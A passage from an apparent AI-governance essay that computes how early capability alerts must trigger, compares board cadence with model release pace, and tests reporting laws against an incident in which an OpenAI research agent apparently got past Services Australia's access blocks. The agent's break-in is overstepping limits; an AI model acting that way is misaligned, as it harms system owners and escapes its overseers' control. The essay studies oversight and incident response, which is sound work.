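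If OpenAI had counted the 25 May incident as an alert, it would have had 25 days to act. It probably could not have trained the behaviour out of its models in that time, but it could have restricted what research agents could reach. The incident became public on 16 September, 114 days after its discovery, compared with a gap of 38 days for the most recent of the listed incidents. Whether 25 days is enough depends on how long the company needs to respond. For indicators that grow at a known rate, the company can compare the time available with the time it needs in advance.

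### How early an alert must come

Warning time has to be at least as long as response time. For an indicator that rises by a fixed amount each week, a simple subtraction gives the alert level. Many AI capabilities instead grow by a fixed percentage, so what counts is the number of doublings between the alert and the limit:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ alert level).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. An alert at half the limit leaves one doubling, and an alert at a quarter leaves two. Response time is a sum:

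response time = measuring interval + analysis + decision + time to build safeguards.

Suppose a company tracks the length of the hacking tasks its best model can complete, with a limit of 40 hours and an alert at 10. On the UK AI Security Institute's trend, this length doubles every 4.7 months, so the two doublings from 10 to 40 hours give the company 9.4 months of warning. The company measures once a quarter, a month before each board meeting. Staff spend that month analysing the results, the board decides at the meeting, and engineers need six months to build the safeguards. If the model passes 10 hours just after a measurement, the response takes 3 + 1 + 0 + 6 = 10 months, and the safeguards arrive about two and a half weeks after the model reaches the limit.

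To find the highest alert level that works, set the two times equal and solve for the alert:

alert level ÷ limit = 2^(−response time ÷ doubling time) = 2^(−10 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 0.23.

The alert must therefore come at 23% of the limit, or about 9 hours. If the length doubles every four months, the share falls to 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, and the alert must come at 7 hours.

Only the 4.7-month figure comes from measurements. The limit, the first alert level and every part of the response time are invented. The four-month figure represents a somewhat faster trend, which is plausible because newer models have outpaced the institute's estimate. Six months for the safeguards may be optimistic, since RAND researchers warn that the strictest protections for model weights can take years.

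The same formula shows which delays are worth cutting.

| Company's routine | Response time | Highest alert level, doubling in 4.7 months | Highest alert level, doubling in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly readings, six months to build safeguards | 10 months | 23% of limit | 18% of limit |
| Monthly readings, six months to build | 8 months | 31% | 25% |
| Monthly readings, safeguards half built in advance | 5 months | 48% | 42% |
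| Monthly readings, safeguards ready in advance | 2 months | 74% | 71% |

The last three rows keep the month of analysis and assume that somebody can decide at once. Monthly readings alone save two months. Building the safeguards in advance saves up to six, but the company risks paying for protection it doesn't need yet. Low alert levels also have a drawback. An alert at 18% of the limit will come when the danger still seems remote, and executives may get used to ignoring such alerts.

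If a company underestimates the growth rate, its alert will come too late. The institute first estimated a doubling every eight months. A company with a response time of ten months that used this estimate would have set its alert at 42% of the limit. At the true doubling time of 4.7 months, that alert gives 5.9 months of warning, about four months too few. A company should therefore calculate the alert with the fastest plausible doubling time and recalculate it whenever the estimate changes.

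The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a company sees its capabilities jump with each new model. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of 22 targets and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, broke ten. With a limit of ten targets and an alert at 23% of that, Sol would have been below the alert and Astra at the limit. No alert set above one target would have triggered before Astra. Testing during training helps because it detects part of the rise before the model is finished.

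### More models than board meetings

Ten months is a long time in this industry. Even a partial list of the 2026 releases is crowded:

| Developer | Models and month of first release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex (February), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 Sol (June), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Claude Mythos Preview (April, restricted), Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) |
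| Z.AI | GLM-5.2 (June), GLM-5.3 (August) |

If GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered an alert on 5 February, a company with a ten-month response time would have finished its safeguards on 5 December. OpenAI released four stronger models between those dates, and one of them was already Critical in cybersecurity.

The median model stays at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index for about seven weeks. On average, the top model would change almost twice between quarterly board meetings and about six times in ten months. This measures competition more than danger, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one and may be better at something harmless. Still, a board that meets quarterly will often discuss indicator readings for a model its own company has already replaced.

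A developer can also announce a possible risk and begin a release between two board meetings. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after it announced that it could not rule out Critical. If a board meets every 91 days and the timing is random, a 27-day window includes a regular meeting about 30% of the time (27 ÷ 91).

### Readings and decisions at matching speed

Some indicators can run continuously because computers produce them as a by-product of the work. Others need people, and no dashboard makes them faster.

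| How often a useful reading is possible | Indicators | Who should be able to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Connections out of sealed environments, monitoring coverage, number of people able to copy the weights, flagged accounts | Staff on duty, who can stop the activity without asking |
| Every few days | Automated capability tests, automated attacks on safeguards, unfinished reviews | The chief executive or a named deputy |
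| Every few weeks | Expert attacks on safeguards, trials on real software, outside assessments, anonymous staff surveys | The board's safety committee or its delegate |
| Every few months | The lag of open-weight models, trends across the industry, the state of outside defences | The full board |

A company can use fast indicators to decide when to start slower ones. For example, if an automated hacking score passes its alert level during training, the company can book the experts who will test the model on a real browser, rather than waiting until the model is finished. This shortens the measuring interval, but the analysis still takes a month.

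Continuous readings help only if somebody can act on them as fast as they arrive. In September, OpenAI's staff did not act that quickly despite a prompt alarm. Boards and chief executives cannot take part in decisions at that pace. They can instead give staff authority in advance and check afterwards how staff used it.

Boards need a standing delegate to make decisions that can't wait for the next committee meeting but are too important to leave to the executives who want the launch. A decision can't wait if the release or the harm could come before that meeting. Companies that release a frontier model every two or three months will face such decisions often enough that relying on emergency meetings is a poor plan.

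The delegate should be a non-executive director, with a deputy for when the first can't be reached. To limit the damage from one person's bad judgement, the delegate could have the power to halt a release or an internal use for up to seven days (an invented figure), but not to approve anything the committee would normally decide. The committee then has a week to meet. One real objection is that a nervous delegate could delay the company's work by several weeks a year, but the committee can replace a delegate whose halts it keeps overturning.

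However, a delegate needs information to act on. In the Medicare case, the security team would have had to inform the delegate on about 12 August, so the escalation rule has to cover incidents at other organisations as well as launches.

### The legal deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

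The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four cases:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

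New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the general deadline to 72 hours. Its definition of an incident largely follows California's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to file a first report on serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days after that. Staged reporting fits Kwon's lesson because the first report doesn't need to be complete.

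All of these deadlines concern incidents, which are lagging signals, but the EU's AI Act also sets a deadline for a leading one. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ computing operations, or of learning that it will. The amount of computation is a poor guide to how well a model can attack a hardened browser, but developers can calculate it before training starts, so this deadline can pass long before the model is finished.

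### Would they have shortened the Medicare delay?

Suppose first that each rule had been in force and had covered the case. Counting from 12 August, the latest possible reporting dates would have been these:

| Rule | Deadline | Latest report | Days saved, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 27 August | 14 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |

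Even the strictest deadline would have saved less than a third of the time. Every deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so none could have shortened the 54 days that detection took. Such deadlines also give companies a small reason not to search their old logs, since no report is due on an incident that nobody discovers. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring each report to state when the incident happened as well as when the company discovered it.

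Probably none of the three would have applied. The agent injured nobody, and its access to aggregate health statistics was far from a catastrophe. California's fourth case comes closest, but the agent got around Services Australia's blocks, and neither IT-Online nor Information Age reports that it deceived OpenAI. The quarterly summaries cover models used only internally, as this one was, but they concern assessments of catastrophic risk, so they would not have to include a break-in at a statistics website. New York's law was not yet in force.

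The EU code fits better because it counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. But the EU's duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, and OpenAI had no plans to release this one. OpenAI's own Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Under the framework, OpenAI promises to report to authorities "within the required deadlines" and decides for itself whether any other outside contact is advisable.

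The rules also direct reports to the wrong recipient for this case. A report to California's emergency office or the European Commission would not have reached the Australian government unless the recipient passed it on. None of the three requires a developer to tell the owner of a system that its model broke into it, although the owner is the one who can close the gap and check what else went through it.

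Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, and Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

The most useful rule for a case like this one would give a developer 24 hours from discovery to reach a named person at the affected organisation and another at the national cyber agency, and would count each notice as delivered only when that person confirms it. In the Medicare break-in, it would have cut the 29-day delay to one day, and a phone call would probably have replaced most of the 35.5 hours in the inbox. The rule would produce some false alarms, because a developer that reports within a day will sometimes report a break-in that turns out to be ordinary use of a public website. By OpenAI's account, the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the other three Australian bodies, may have been ordinary use of this kind. The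 agents there seem to have downloaded only public statistics, and their attempts to get past the access controls failed.
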